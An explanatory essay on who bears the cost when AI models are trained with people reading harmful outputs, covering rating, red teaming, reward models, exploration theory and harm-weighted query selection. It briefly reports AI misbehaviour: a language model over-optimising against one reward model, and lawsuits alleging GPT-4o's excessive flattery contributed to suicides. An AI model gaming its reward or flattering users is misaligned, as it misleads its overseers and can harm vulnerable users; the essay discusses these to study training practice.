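# Who bears the cost when AI models are trained and tested by showing people harmful outputs

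## How harmful model outputs come to be shown to people

Companies that develop AI models pay people to judge the models' outputs, and they use the judgments to correct the models. Some of these outputs are harmful, such as violent or sexual text, help with a crime, or degrading pictures of real people. Most of the people who see them are data workers, a term that covers people who compare and label model outputs, people paid to provoke bad outputs, and content moderators who review what users post on platforms. An exposure is one instance of someone reading, seeing or hearing a harmful output.

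In one task for Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, a contractor sees a user's request, the picture the user uploaded and two edits Copilot made of it, then picks the edit that better follows the request, according to TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos*. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) quotes instructions that tell contractors to go with their first impression when in doubt. Nobody asks them whether the request broke a rule, so when a user wants a sexualised version of a real woman's photograph, the contractor has to say which edit better follows that request. Contractors on the project also saw pro-anorexia material, and one of them wrote, "I recoiled."

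### From one choice to a trained model

The Copilot task is an example of preference collection, in which a developer shows people two or more outputs and records which they judge better or worse. People who do this for pay are called raters, and each request for a judgment is called a query. The process is much the same for text. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique several responses.

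One choice is worth little by itself. Developers gather thousands and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every output a score, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer output A to output B:

P(A over B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to about 88. Training adjusts the scores until they give the raters' actual choices a high probability. Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The basic rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes an output more probable if the reward model gives it a better than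 even chance of beating its rival, and less probable if the chance is worse than even. No person needs to look at these outputs, because the reward model scores them instead.

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google responded to press reports about its raters by saying that ratings measure how well its systems perform and do not directly affect its models. Raters are exposed to the same harmful outputs whether or not their ratings affect the models.

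### Why developers look for bad outputs

Developers expose people to harmful outputs partly to find rare faults. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A rater who reads ordinary conversations will probably never see it, but if each of the more than 900 million ChatGPT users whom Cox mentions held one conversation, the fault would appear about 9,000 times. Developers therefore pay people to look for such faults through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful outputs so that the developer can fix the faults behind them.

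*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and unusually full account of how showing people harmful outputs fits into training. Researchers at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and try to provoke it. At every turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation went on from there. The data contain about 44,000 of these comparisons, so workers read some 88,000 responses while looking for harm, though many were probably harmless. The total they read was higher, because the researchers dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the faintest preference.

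The design made conversations steadily more harmful. Bai and colleagues wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, partly for separate research on harmfulness, but they came to believe that the method made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers mostly choose the better response. Some of the exposure therefore served research more than training, and a developer interested only in training might have needed less of it.

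The other reason is that the reward model is unreliable on kinds of output that no one has judged. Bai and colleagues found that theirs, which had been trained only on model-written text, scored a researcher's fluent but subtly wrong answer far above an honest admission of ignorance. They also split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a language model against the first and used the second to check the results. The two gave roughly the same scores up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model was learning to score well with one particular reward model.

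Developers can reduce this risk by asking people about the outputs the reward model is least sure of. Exploration means trying outputs of uncertain quality in order to learn, instead of giving the output believed best. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that without enough exploration a model may turn away too early from little-explored regions that contain good behaviour. In the method of Asghari and colleagues, the language model writes sixteen responses to a prompt, and a hundred slightly different versions of the reward model predict which response would win in each possible pairing. The method then queries the pair on which these predictions vary most. Asghari and colleagues use this variance to measure informativeness, meaning how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about what people want.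 An informative pair need not be harmful. In one of their examples, one response labels a remark about drinking water as positive and the other labels it as neutral.

### Fixed datasets and online collection

A developer can collect all its human judgments on outputs from one early version of a model and train on that fixed dataset. It can also ask people to judge outputs from the newest version during training, which is called online preference collection. The frequency of updates varies. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Asghari and colleagues compared a periodic scheme, which updates the model after every 25,600 choices, with an online one that updates it after every 64.

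Developers have reason to collect new labels after each round of training, because the training changes what the model produces. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on a first, mediocre set of outputs becomes miscalibrated once the outputs score higher, so people must label new ones, at considerable expense. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) likewise says that online data, which is collected during training, covers more of the possible prompts and responses. The new outputs also have new faults, especially answers that score well for bad reasons, a problem known as over-optimisation.

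It is harder to say whether online collection means more exposure. With a fixed dataset, the reading stops when the dataset is complete, whereas online collection can continue as long as training does. But online collection may also need far fewer judgments. Using online updates and exploration together, Asghari and colleagues matched the result of 200,000 fixed-dataset choices with fewer than 20,000. Their "raters" were a simulator built on a larger model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies the same loop of collecting, training and collecting again, also used a larger model to simulate raters. Such experiments can be used to estimate how many judgments training needs, but not how judging affects people. Bai and colleagues used human raters, but their online batch held 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and none from red teaming. The outputs those raters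 saw were improving, according to the reward model's own scores.

### Who sees the outputs

Employees of the developer are often the first to test a model. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that employees have secure jobs and technical knowledge, but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request or speak publicly about what they saw. Developers also contract experts to test for particular risks; OpenAI recruited more than fifty before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that expert teams usually have fewer time limits and sometimes receive versions of a model without its safety guardrails, which presumably makes harmful outputs easier to obtain.

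Raters hired through vendors are a much larger group. A vendor is a company that recruits and manages data workers for a developer or platform. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document stating that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that people who do this work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Mercor, a vendor that supplies contractors for OpenAI's projects, calls them experts, so this group is not clearly separate from the previous one.

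Finally, members of the public also test models. Gillespie and colleagues report that over 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, tried to provoke harmful outputs from leading models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Ordinary users also find faults, mostly by accident, and some report them by clicking a button.

When developers use raters hired by a vendor, they pass the work on through the vendor, but responsibility is passed on less reliably. The vendor Turing, for instance, has advertised for raters in the United States to evaluate Google's Gemini, on condition that they connect their own Google apps, such as Gmail and Photos, to the model. Google has wellness standards for people who review graphic, violent or sexual content, but it expects its suppliers to carry them out. In an earlier case, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported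 that outsourced workers had labelled toxic text to make ChatGPT safer. Gillespie and colleagues argue that when companies pass work piecemeal to a workforce scattered over many countries, the work becomes harder to trace and labour protections become harder to assert.

### Rating, red teaming and content moderation

Content moderators have done comparable work for much longer than raters or red-teamers, and researchers know more about how it affects them. How far that evidence applies to raters and red-teamers depends on what the jobs have in common.

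| | Rating | Red teaming | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Compare or score outputs | Provoke harmful outputs and document them | Decide whether posted material may stay |
| Source of the material | A model, sometimes working from a real user's words or photographs | A model answering the tester's own prompts | Platform users, often showing real events |
| Usual form | Text or images | Mostly text | Text, images and video |
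| How harm turns up | Unannounced, among harmless tasks | On purpose, as a mark of success | As the substance of the job |

Moderators have reported post-traumatic stress disorder and secondary traumatic stress, which means trauma-like symptoms in people exposed to others' suffering through their work. Moderators who watch a recording of an assault are seeing a real victim, so their experience is at best an analogy for raters who read about an assault that a model invented. It is more relevant to the Copilot contractors, who see the uncensored faces of real people.

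Unlike most moderators, a red-teamer takes on the persona of, say, a harasser or a trafficker, plans what that person would try, and then reads the result. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) calls this interactional labour and traces red-teamers' particular mental health needs to it. Gillespie and colleagues stress the risk of moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent what one believes is wrong. A survey of moderators that covered only trauma symptoms would miss it. However, a student group whose work is described in Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) thought that red teaming may give workers more agency than moderation does. Both ideas are plausible, but Gillespie and colleagues concede that there is little empirical research on red-teamers to test either.

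Job titles are a poor guide to which of these tasks a person does. Rachel Sawyer became a "generalist rater" for Google's AI products in 2024 and at first worked on summaries of meeting notes, occasionally flagging a violent or sexually explicit output. Later she only flagged such material, according to a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). She says she had no warning and signed no consent form. The evidence on moderators is probably more relevant to someone in her position than her title suggests.

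### The kinds of cost

Psychological harm gets most of the attention, but workers who never read anything upsetting can still face other losses, such as unpaid time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union on data workers in the United States, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among their conditions.

Workers can lose income by refusing a task. Bai and colleagues warned their red-teamers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. Such an offer protects people only if the other task is available and pays about as well. By contrast, Stanford HAI describes a worker on a crowdsourcing platform who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, with no guidance and no informed consent. Students who heard the story noted that disturbing work may be the best-paid work available, and that people who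 live on this income often do not feel free to choose something else.

In principle, legal liability falls on companies. Moderators have sued their employers over psychological harm, and The Cairo Review of Global Affairs' *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinationals should answer for the wellbeing of data workers worldwide. Liability also gives employers a reason not to monitor their red-teamers' mental health because, as Gillespie and colleagues observe, bad findings would increase the employers' legal risk.

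Faults that nobody finds end up harming users. Several lawsuits allege that the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o model contributed to suicides, and Project Lily contractors now rate outputs partly to reduce flattery. Cutting workers' exposure could therefore shift harm to users, unless the developer can find the same faults another way, such as through AI feedback, in which a model judges outputs in place of a rater. More exposure doesn't guarantee safety either. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers who were short of time kept to the risks that were easiest to provoke, so harder ones may have gone entirely untested. Some raters also don't try to rate accurately. One contractor who has worked on models for several companies told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating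 too.

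## What theory says about informative outputs and who should see them

Developers' choice of which outputs to show raters partly determines whether they can reduce raters' exposure without leaving more faults for users to encounter. Researchers have worked out in detail which queries teach a reward model most. Others have studied who bears the burden when a system tries uncertain options in order to learn, though mostly with users and patients in mind. Very little of this work accounts for an output's effect on the person who reads it, so applying it to raters takes some adaptation.

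### What one comparison can teach

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a rater's choice between two outputs only from the gap between their scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not as an absolute measure. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a harmless query from one that upsets the rater, because two cheerful summaries half a point apart give the same probability as two descriptions of torture half a point apart.

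To decide which pair to show, a developer needs an estimate of what the answer would teach. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of uncertainty, and a question whose answer is 99 per cent predictable carries about 0.08. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which concerns robots that learn what people want, gives the expected information gain of a query as a difference:

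I = (uncertainty about the person's answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known)

The subtraction removes the person's indecision, which learning cannot reduce. A good query therefore has an answer that the model cannot predict but the person can give easily. Suppose a developer has two versions of a reward model, each equally likely to be right, and is considering four pairs.

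| Pair | Chance that the rater prefers the first output, according to each version | Information gain | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal and a vile output | 99% and 97% | 0.004 bits | 1 |
| Two bad outputs of different kinds | 90% and 10% | 0.53 bits | 2 |
| Two nearly identical bad outputs | 50% and 50% | 0 bits | 2 |
| Two harmless outputs of different kinds | 90% and 10% | 0.53 bits | 0 |

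When a rater compares the refusal with the vile output, both versions already predict the answer, so the rater reads something vile and the developer learns almost nothing. The two bad outputs of different kinds might be a detailed threat and a crude slur, which the two versions rank in opposite orders. A rater can decide between those rankings, and the developer learns more than a hundred times as much, but the rater has to read both outputs. The most informative query may therefore involve the most exposure, even if it does not contain the worst output.

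The usual training formula leads to the same conclusion. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives it as a penalty of −log P for each choice, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The slope of that penalty means that each choice pushes the two outputs' scores apart with a force of 1 − P. The force is 0.01 when the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 99 per cent, and 0.5 when it scored the two outputs equally.

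However, a comparison can be difficult without being informative. When two bad outputs are nearly identical, the rater has no real preference and chooses almost at random. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels for such pairs may become noisy and expensive. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, describes uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is least certain. That rule can easily pick near-duplicates. The review also describes methods that use Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. If scores are weighted sums of an output's features, the Fisher information in one comparison grows with P × (1 − P) and with the square of the difference between the two outputs' features. Near-duplicates have almost no difference in features, so they contribute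 almost nothing. The best pairs have similar scores but different features, and two bad outputs with different faults fit that description well.

A developer can learn as much, in bits, from a comparison of two harmless outputs as from a comparison of two harmful ones, but learning how people rank summaries won't show how they rank threats. *Asking Easy Questions* uses "easy" to mean that a person can answer with confidence. A rater may be quite certain which of two outputs is worse and still find both distressing to read.

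### Why developers may still want the worst outputs

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, trained reward models for simulated tasks, such as steering around a trap, by composing hypothetical behaviour and asking a user to label it. Each round produced four queries:

- the behaviour on which several reward models disagreed most
- the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to catch behaviour that scores well for bad reasons
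- the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward
- the behaviour least like anything the user had already labelled

Reddy and colleagues included the lowest-scoring behaviour because it helped in practice, by supplying unsafe examples that ordinary data lacked, though they did not think it approximated the value of information. In the trap task, their reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent that used it never entered one. Two comparison methods, which could show the user only what happened in the training environment, recognised none, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The task was designed to be hard for these methods, since agents in training started far from the trap and rarely reached it. Even so, the result is a reason not to conclude from the information formula alone that raters never need to see the worst outputs.

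Reddy and colleagues describe their method as safe because the system only has to generate hypothetical unsafe states, not visit them. This protects a robot and its surroundings but not a rater, because a hypothetical threat is as unpleasant to read as one from a released model. The experiments used simulated users, so the problem did not come up.

Reddy and colleagues also give each query a bonus for realism, with an adjustable weight. Unrealistic queries helped in the trap task, but in a car-racing game the agent did best when every query was realistic. A language model developer could similarly limit how far queries stray from what the released model might write. This would spare raters some grotesque outputs that no user would ever see, but it might also hide rare faults.

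### How many outputs to show

A developer often does not know in advance which outputs are harmful, and has to decide how many to show a person. Suppose each output is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, and a rater reads k of them. The developer finds a fault if at least one is harmful, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. On average, the rater reads kp harmful outputs. With p = 0.1, the figures are as follows.

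| Outputs shown (k) | Chance of finding a fault | Expected exposures | Exposures divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.4 | 1.16 |

Reading four outputs instead of one quadruples the expected exposures but makes finding a fault only 3.4 times as likely, because a batch with two or more harmful outputs counts as one success. If those outputs have different faults, the extra reading is still useful.

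A rater who can stop at the first harmful output sees at most one per batch, so with four outputs the expected number of exposures falls from 0.4 to 0.34. Stopping early suits a search for faults but not preference collection, because the rater has to read both outputs to compare them.

Responses from one model to one prompt tend to share their faults, so assuming independence overstates the chance of finding one. If all four responses are identical, that chance stays at 10 per cent, while the rater still has 0.4 expected exposures. A developer who shows several outputs at once should therefore make them as different as possible.

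The same formulas show that red teaming greatly reduces the reading needed to find a fault without much changing the expected number of exposures. For a fault that appears in one output out of 100,000, a developer needs about 69,000 ordinary outputs for an even chance of finding it, and the people who read them can expect about 0.7 exposures in total. If red-teamers can raise the rate to one in ten, seven outputs are enough, and the expected exposures are again 0.7. But exposures that would have been spread over months of reading, and probably over many readers, can all reach one person in an afternoon.

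### Putting a price on harm

A developer can bring the reader into the calculation by subtracting a charge for harm from the value of each query, then choosing the query with the highest

I − λh

Here, I is the expected information gain, h is the expected harm to the rater, and λ is the amount of information that offsets one unit of harm. The table gives the result for three invented queries at three values of λ.

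| Query | I | h | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.09 | **0.05** |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | **0.26** | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.24 | **0.20** | 0.00 |

Query B is the most informative and is the best choice when harm gets little weight (λ below 0.033). Query C is best when λ is between 0.033 and 0.375, because it provides five sixths of B's information with a quarter of the harm. Query A is best from 0.375 to 1. Above 1, the harm from even A outweighs the value of its information, so the developer should not ask any of the three.

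*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) already subtracts a cost from the information gain of each question a robot asks, and ends the questioning when further questions are not worth their cost. In tests with simulated users on four tasks, this rule stopped at close to the best possible total of information minus cost. However, the cost in those tests measured how hard a question was to interpret, not distress.

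#### Who sets the price

In practice the developer sets λ, often without having thought about it, because using a method that ignores harm is the same as setting λ to zero. Developers feel the harm to raters only indirectly, through staff turnover, careless labels, lawsuits and bad publicity, so they will probably set λ too low. Raters would presumably set it higher, but they don't suffer the consequences of the faults that would then go undetected. There is a case for giving the decision to someone who answers to both groups, as ethics committees do in medical research.

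*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) drew on research ethics in this way to consider AI systems that experiment on their users. It used three principles: respect for persons, which requires protecting people's autonomy; beneficence, which requires minimising risk; and justice, which requires distributing risk fairly. Subtracting λh addresses only beneficence, because a developer could give harm a large weight and still send every harmful query to one rater who never agreed to see them.

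#### Why harm is hard to measure

The developer has to estimate h before anyone reads the output, which requires a model that predicts harm. Its predictions are likely to be least accurate for unfamiliar outputs, which are often the informative ones. The reward model can't be used instead, because its scores have no zero point and reflect how well an output serves the user who asked for it. Confidently wrong advice about the dose of a medicine may be dangerous to a user but merely dull to a rater. A fluent depiction of sexual violence may score well on following instructions and still be dreadful to read.

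Harm also differs between people. A description of a car crash may have little effect on one rater but distress another who has survived one. Some effects take months to appear.

Errors in h matter as much as errors in λ, because the formula uses only the product of h and λ. A developer who sets λ at 0.1 but underestimates every harm by a factor of five will choose as if λ were 0.02, and will pick B instead of C. Readers therefore learn very little from a published λ unless the developer also explains how it measures h.

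Harm to raters can also make their answers less informative. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fatigue among the things that shape real labels, along with unclear instructions and disagreement about values. If upsetting queries tire raters, their later answers become noisier and the developer learns less from them. Even a developer who cared only about information would then have a reason to set λ above zero.

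#### What recent methods count

Research from 2025 and 2026 on choosing queries does not appear to include any method that subtracts harm to the reader from a query's value. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) comes closest, because it considers people's mood and fatigue when deciding who should label an item. Its discussion of how to choose annotators focuses on label accuracy, since a model trained on wrong labels will repeat the errors. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system that selects outputs for preference collection, is more typical. Its impact statement describes relying less on human annotation as a gain in efficiency and warns of biased judgments and over-optimisation, but does not mention distress.

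Older work came closer to addressing the harm to people who view toxic content. *On the Design of Strategic Task Recommendations for Sustainable Crowdsourcing-Based Content Moderation* (2021) models moderation as a game in which a platform recommends a task and the worker either accepts it or picks another. The aim is to take the worker's mental state into account and prevent burn-out. *REAL* (2023) presents a method for choosing texts for people to label. It cites a description of labelling toxic content as "mental torture" and argues that needing fewer labels is good for labellers' mental health.

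That argument holds only if the queries that remain are not much more harmful than the ones the method removes. If a selection rule halves the number of queries but triples the share that contain something harmful, exposure rises by half. Rules that select queries on which reward models disagree could well have this effect, since reward models are usually trained on fewer examples of harmful outputs than of ordinary ones. Anyone who claims that raters benefit from having fewer queries to label should also count how many harmful outputs they see.

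### Spreading exposure or concentrating it

So far the calculation has treated each query separately, but a person's exposures accumulate. A developer who needs 100 exposures can divide them among many raters or few, and the better choice depends on how harm grows with the number of exposures per person. The table compares two invented curves. In the first, a person's harm is the square of their number of exposures, so each exposure adds more harm than the one before. In the second, harm is the square root of that number, so each exposure adds less.

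| How 100 exposures are divided | Total harm if harm is the square of dose | Total harm if harm is the square root of dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person sees 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 5 people see 20 each | 2,000 | 22 |
| 10 people see 10 each | 1,000 | 32 |
| 100 people see 1 each | 100 | 100 |

If harm to each person rises faster than the dose, spreading the exposures across as many people as possible minimizes total harm. If the first exposures do most of the damage, total harm is lower when fewer people are involved. If harm is proportional to dose, total harm is the same however the exposures are divided.

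Nobody has established which curve better describes raters. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of content moderators, notes that the literature generally infers more harm from more exposure, but its own participants worked hours too similar to show the shape of the relationship. According to *HateBuffer* (2025), which is about softening hate speech before moderators read it, repeated exposure can make people either more sensitive or numb. Growing sensitivity would favour spreading exposure across more people. A numb moderator reacts less to the next exposure, which seems to favour concentrating it on fewer people, but *HateBuffer* counts numbness and the accompanying loss of empathy as psychological damage.

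A person who has a hundred exposures in a week has less chance to recover than one who has them over a year. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) proposes that moderators work in rotation, with extended breaks modelled on academic sabbaticals, so that harm does not build up. Rotation spreads exposure over time as well as over people, so it makes most sense if people can recover and if harm rises steeply with recent exposure.

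Concentrating exposures on fewer people would be hard to defend even if it did lower total harm. Under the square-root curve, giving all the exposures to one person instead of spreading them across a hundred reduces total harm from 100 to 10, but that person suffers ten times as much as each of the hundred would have. People will disagree about whether the smaller total justifies this, and measuring the curve more accurately would not settle the disagreement.

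A cap on exposures per person is a sensible response to this uncertainty. With a cap of 20, the developer needs at least five people. If the square-root curve is right, the cap raises total harm from 10 to 22. If the square curve is right, it lowers total harm from 10,000 to 2,000. Under either curve, it limits the harm to the worst-affected person. However, the cap has to cover a person's exposures across all companies. Contractors may rate for several, and if each company counts only its own queries, a rater can stay under every cap and still see far too much.

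Caps treat all raters alike, although they differ in what upsets them. A right to skip lets raters act on what they know about themselves, which no developer can estimate as well. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) makes a similar case for tools that let moderators control how much they see, when and for how long. Skipping works best when a warning comes first. If half the raters skip a query only after reading it, the developer needs an average of two readers per label, so the right to skip doubles the exposure. Skipping also changes whose judgments the reward model learns from, because the raters who remain are those the material bothers least. Badly paid raters may not be able to afford to skip, so a low rate of skipping among them is poor evidence that the queries are harmless.

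### Who pays for exploration

The standard mathematical model of exploration is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown, and sees only the reward of the arm it picks. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always picking the best arm. Any method that learns reliably has to try poor arms sometimes, so when each choice affects a different person, some people will get the poor ones. Bird and colleagues warned that companies were trying out such automated experiments on a massive scale, including in transport and healthcare, without enough attention to their particular risks.

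#### Costs that one group's data impose on another

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. The current user would do best with the option that looks best now, and the system tries something else only to help later users.

They also showed that one group's presence can make exploration worse for another. In their example, a navigation service learns which of two bridges is faster. Ninety-five per cent of users belong to a majority that can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge, and about one user in 400 can reach either. The service uses an optimistic rule, which favours options with little data because they might turn out to be good. The majority supplies plenty of data on the top bridge, so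 the service sends users who have a choice over the bottom one. If the minority were alone, most of the data would be about the bottom bridge, and the service would send those users over the top one.

When the top bridge is faster, the majority's presence harms the minority. The minority's regret stays below a constant if it is alone, but grows roughly with the square root of the number of users if the majority is present. When the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's data help the minority. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can come close to the better of the two results in every case, because the two situations are too hard to tell apart. A similar effect is conceivable in preference collection. If a developer has plenty of judgments on harmful English text, a rule that selects queries by uncertainty will favor languages with less data, and the few raters who read those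 languages will get the queries.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, called the bridge example somewhat pathological. It requires the difference between the bridges to shrink as the number of users grows, so that the service never has enough data to tell them apart. If the difference is fixed and the service runs for long enough, the majority can only help. Both results are correct. The long-run analysis ignores losses in the early rounds because they become a negligible share of the total, but a rater on a three-month contract may work only in those rounds.

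Raghavan and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If users and options vary enough, a greedy algorithm that always picks what currently looks best does almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority essentially disappears, because natural variety provides the information that deliberate exploration otherwise would. They assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that every feature varies a little at random. Small random variations in ordinary prompts are unlikely to expose a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, so the result gives little reason to think developers could stop red teaming. It may apply better to common matters of preference, such as tone and length.

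#### Free riders

When one party explores, another can learn by watching and avoid almost all of the losses. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) compares a decision-maker who learns alone with a free rider who watches someone else learn. Even the best learner working alone has regret that grows with the logarithm of time, while the free rider's regret never exceeds a constant.

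This holds if the explorer has tried every arm often enough, or if the explorer's own average regret shrinks towards zero, as it does under standard methods. If the explorer is successful, the free rider can watch which arms the explorer chooses without seeing the rewards. The conditions are stricter when people's tastes differ, because the free rider must then know both the explorers' characteristics and their rewards, and resemble some combination of the explorers.

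Users of a finished chatbot are free riders in roughly this sense. They get a model that produces fewer bad outputs because raters and red-teamers have already seen such outputs. The requirement of resemblance also applies, so users whose language or circumstances no rater shares may gain much less. But in the model of Jung and colleagues, the explorer also ends up with the best arm, and free riding doesn't reduce that benefit. The unfairness is that one party avoids a burden the other has to bear. Raters are worse off than the explorer, because they bear the burden and often have no use for what the developer learns.

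#### Efficient exploration and fair exploration

Baek and Farias asked how groups should share the losses when a central decision-maker controls who explores. In their simplest case, groups A and B both have access to a poor arm worth 0. Group A's best arm is worth 0.5 and group B's is worth 0.7. A loses 0.5 each time the system tries the poor arm on it, and B would lose 0.7. Total loss is therefore smallest when the system explores only with A and lets B benefit from the results.

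They proved that under any policy that minimises total regret in the long run, the group whose best option is worse than every other group's bears as much regret as it would alone. That group therefore gains nothing from sharing data. Their alternative, based on John Nash's theory of bargaining, measures how much each group gains compared with acting alone and maximises the sum of the logarithms of these gains. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, this rule never leaves a group with zero gain.

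In several tests, the fair policy did almost as well overall as the efficient one. In a simulation of the two-group case over 3,000 rounds, its total regret was 4.7 per cent higher. Another test used records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people, to calculate what would happen if a system had to learn the doses. With patients grouped by race, the three groups gained 23.7, 69.2 and 7.6 under the efficient policy, and 25.6, 49.4 and 24.6 under the fair one. The smallest gain more than tripled, while the total fell by less than 1 per cent. In lopsided artificial problems, fairness reduced the total gain much more, by a median of about a third with three groups and about half with fifty.

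Minimising total regret assigns exploration to the people who have least to lose by it, and in the mathematics they have least to lose because their best alternative is poor. Data work has an uncomfortable parallel, since a developer who looks for the cheapest willing raters will tend to select people in the same way, even without an algorithm.

### Where the bandit models fail for raters

The people in these models are users or patients who want a good outcome for themselves. Their loss from exploration is the difference between the option they get and the best one they could have had, so they lose nothing if a poor option turns out to be the best. A rater's loss is different because reading a harmful output does the same damage whether or not the developer learns anything from it.

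The models also assume that the system records each person's loss. A navigation service records a slow journey and sends fewer people along that route. In preference collection, the system records which output the rater preferred but not how the rater felt afterwards, so it cannot learn to avoid harm. The models also add up regret so that a tenth loss of 0.5 counts as much as the first. If harm depends on accumulated exposure, a fair division of regret may still leave some raters with an unfair share of the harm.

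*Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (2021) studies how to persuade people to try uncertain options. It acknowledges that this can put undue risk on one person for the benefit of society, and that withholding information to change someone's behaviour may be manipulative. Raters' consent is different because they know they are doing a job, and in that respect they are better off than an unwitting user. The objection to withholding information still applies if a vendor recruits them without telling them what they will read.

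Above all, raters receive pay instead of better outputs. Baek and Farias compare each group's result with what it would achieve by exploring alone, but no rater would read harmful outputs on their own initiative. The natural comparison is with the rater's next best job, which turns bargaining theory into a theory of wages. Suppose that a batch of judgments is worth 100 to the developer, that making them is as bad for the rater as losing 10, and that the rater has no other work. Nash's solution is a payment of 55, which leaves each side 45 better off. If the rater could earn a net 20 elsewhere, the payment rises to 65.

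Nash's solution therefore pays people far more than is needed to compensate them for the harm, but it pays less to those with worse alternatives. Baek and Farias recognise a similar limit in their own framework. They write that unequal access to good options may be unfair, but it would remain unfair even if there were nothing left to learn, so a theory of fair exploration cannot correct it.

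## Experiments on training with fewer human views of harmful text

Fair compensation becomes easier if raters have less harmful text to read. Researchers have tried to reduce this reading by choosing fewer items for people to label, having models judge outputs in people's place, and using models as red-teamers. All of these methods greatly reduce the total text people read, but they reduce the number of exposures to harmful text by much less, and careful selection of items can even increase it.

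### Choosing fewer items to label

In active learning, a developer trains a model on a few labelled items, uses it to pick the unlabelled items that seem most informative, asks people to label those, and trains again. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) tested this method on classifiers that detect abusive language. They used Wikipedia comments and tweets that people had already labelled, and revealed each label only when the selection rule picked that item. Repeating the experiments with real raters would have been expensive and might have harmed them.

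Each pool contained 20,000 items, of which 50, 10 or 5 per cent were abusive. The classifier, a small pretrained language model, usually started with 20 labelled items, some of them found by searching for offensive keywords. Each later round added labels for the 50 items with the least certain predictions. Kirk and colleagues measured the results with F1, a score that falls both when a classifier misses abuse and when it flags harmless text. After 170 to 300 labels, depending on the pool, the classifier reached 90 per cent of the score it got from training on all 20,000. On the Wikipedia pool with 5 per cent abuse, it eventually scored 0.855, compared with 0.807 from full training.

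Most of this saving came from the pretrained classifier, which learns quickly even from random items, rather than from active selection. On the Wikipedia pools with 5 and 10 per cent abuse, random selection needed only 100 to 150 more labels than active selection. But people would have had to read a larger share of abuse with active selection, because the chosen items moved towards an even split between abusive and harmless. Random samples contained about the same share of abuse as the pool.

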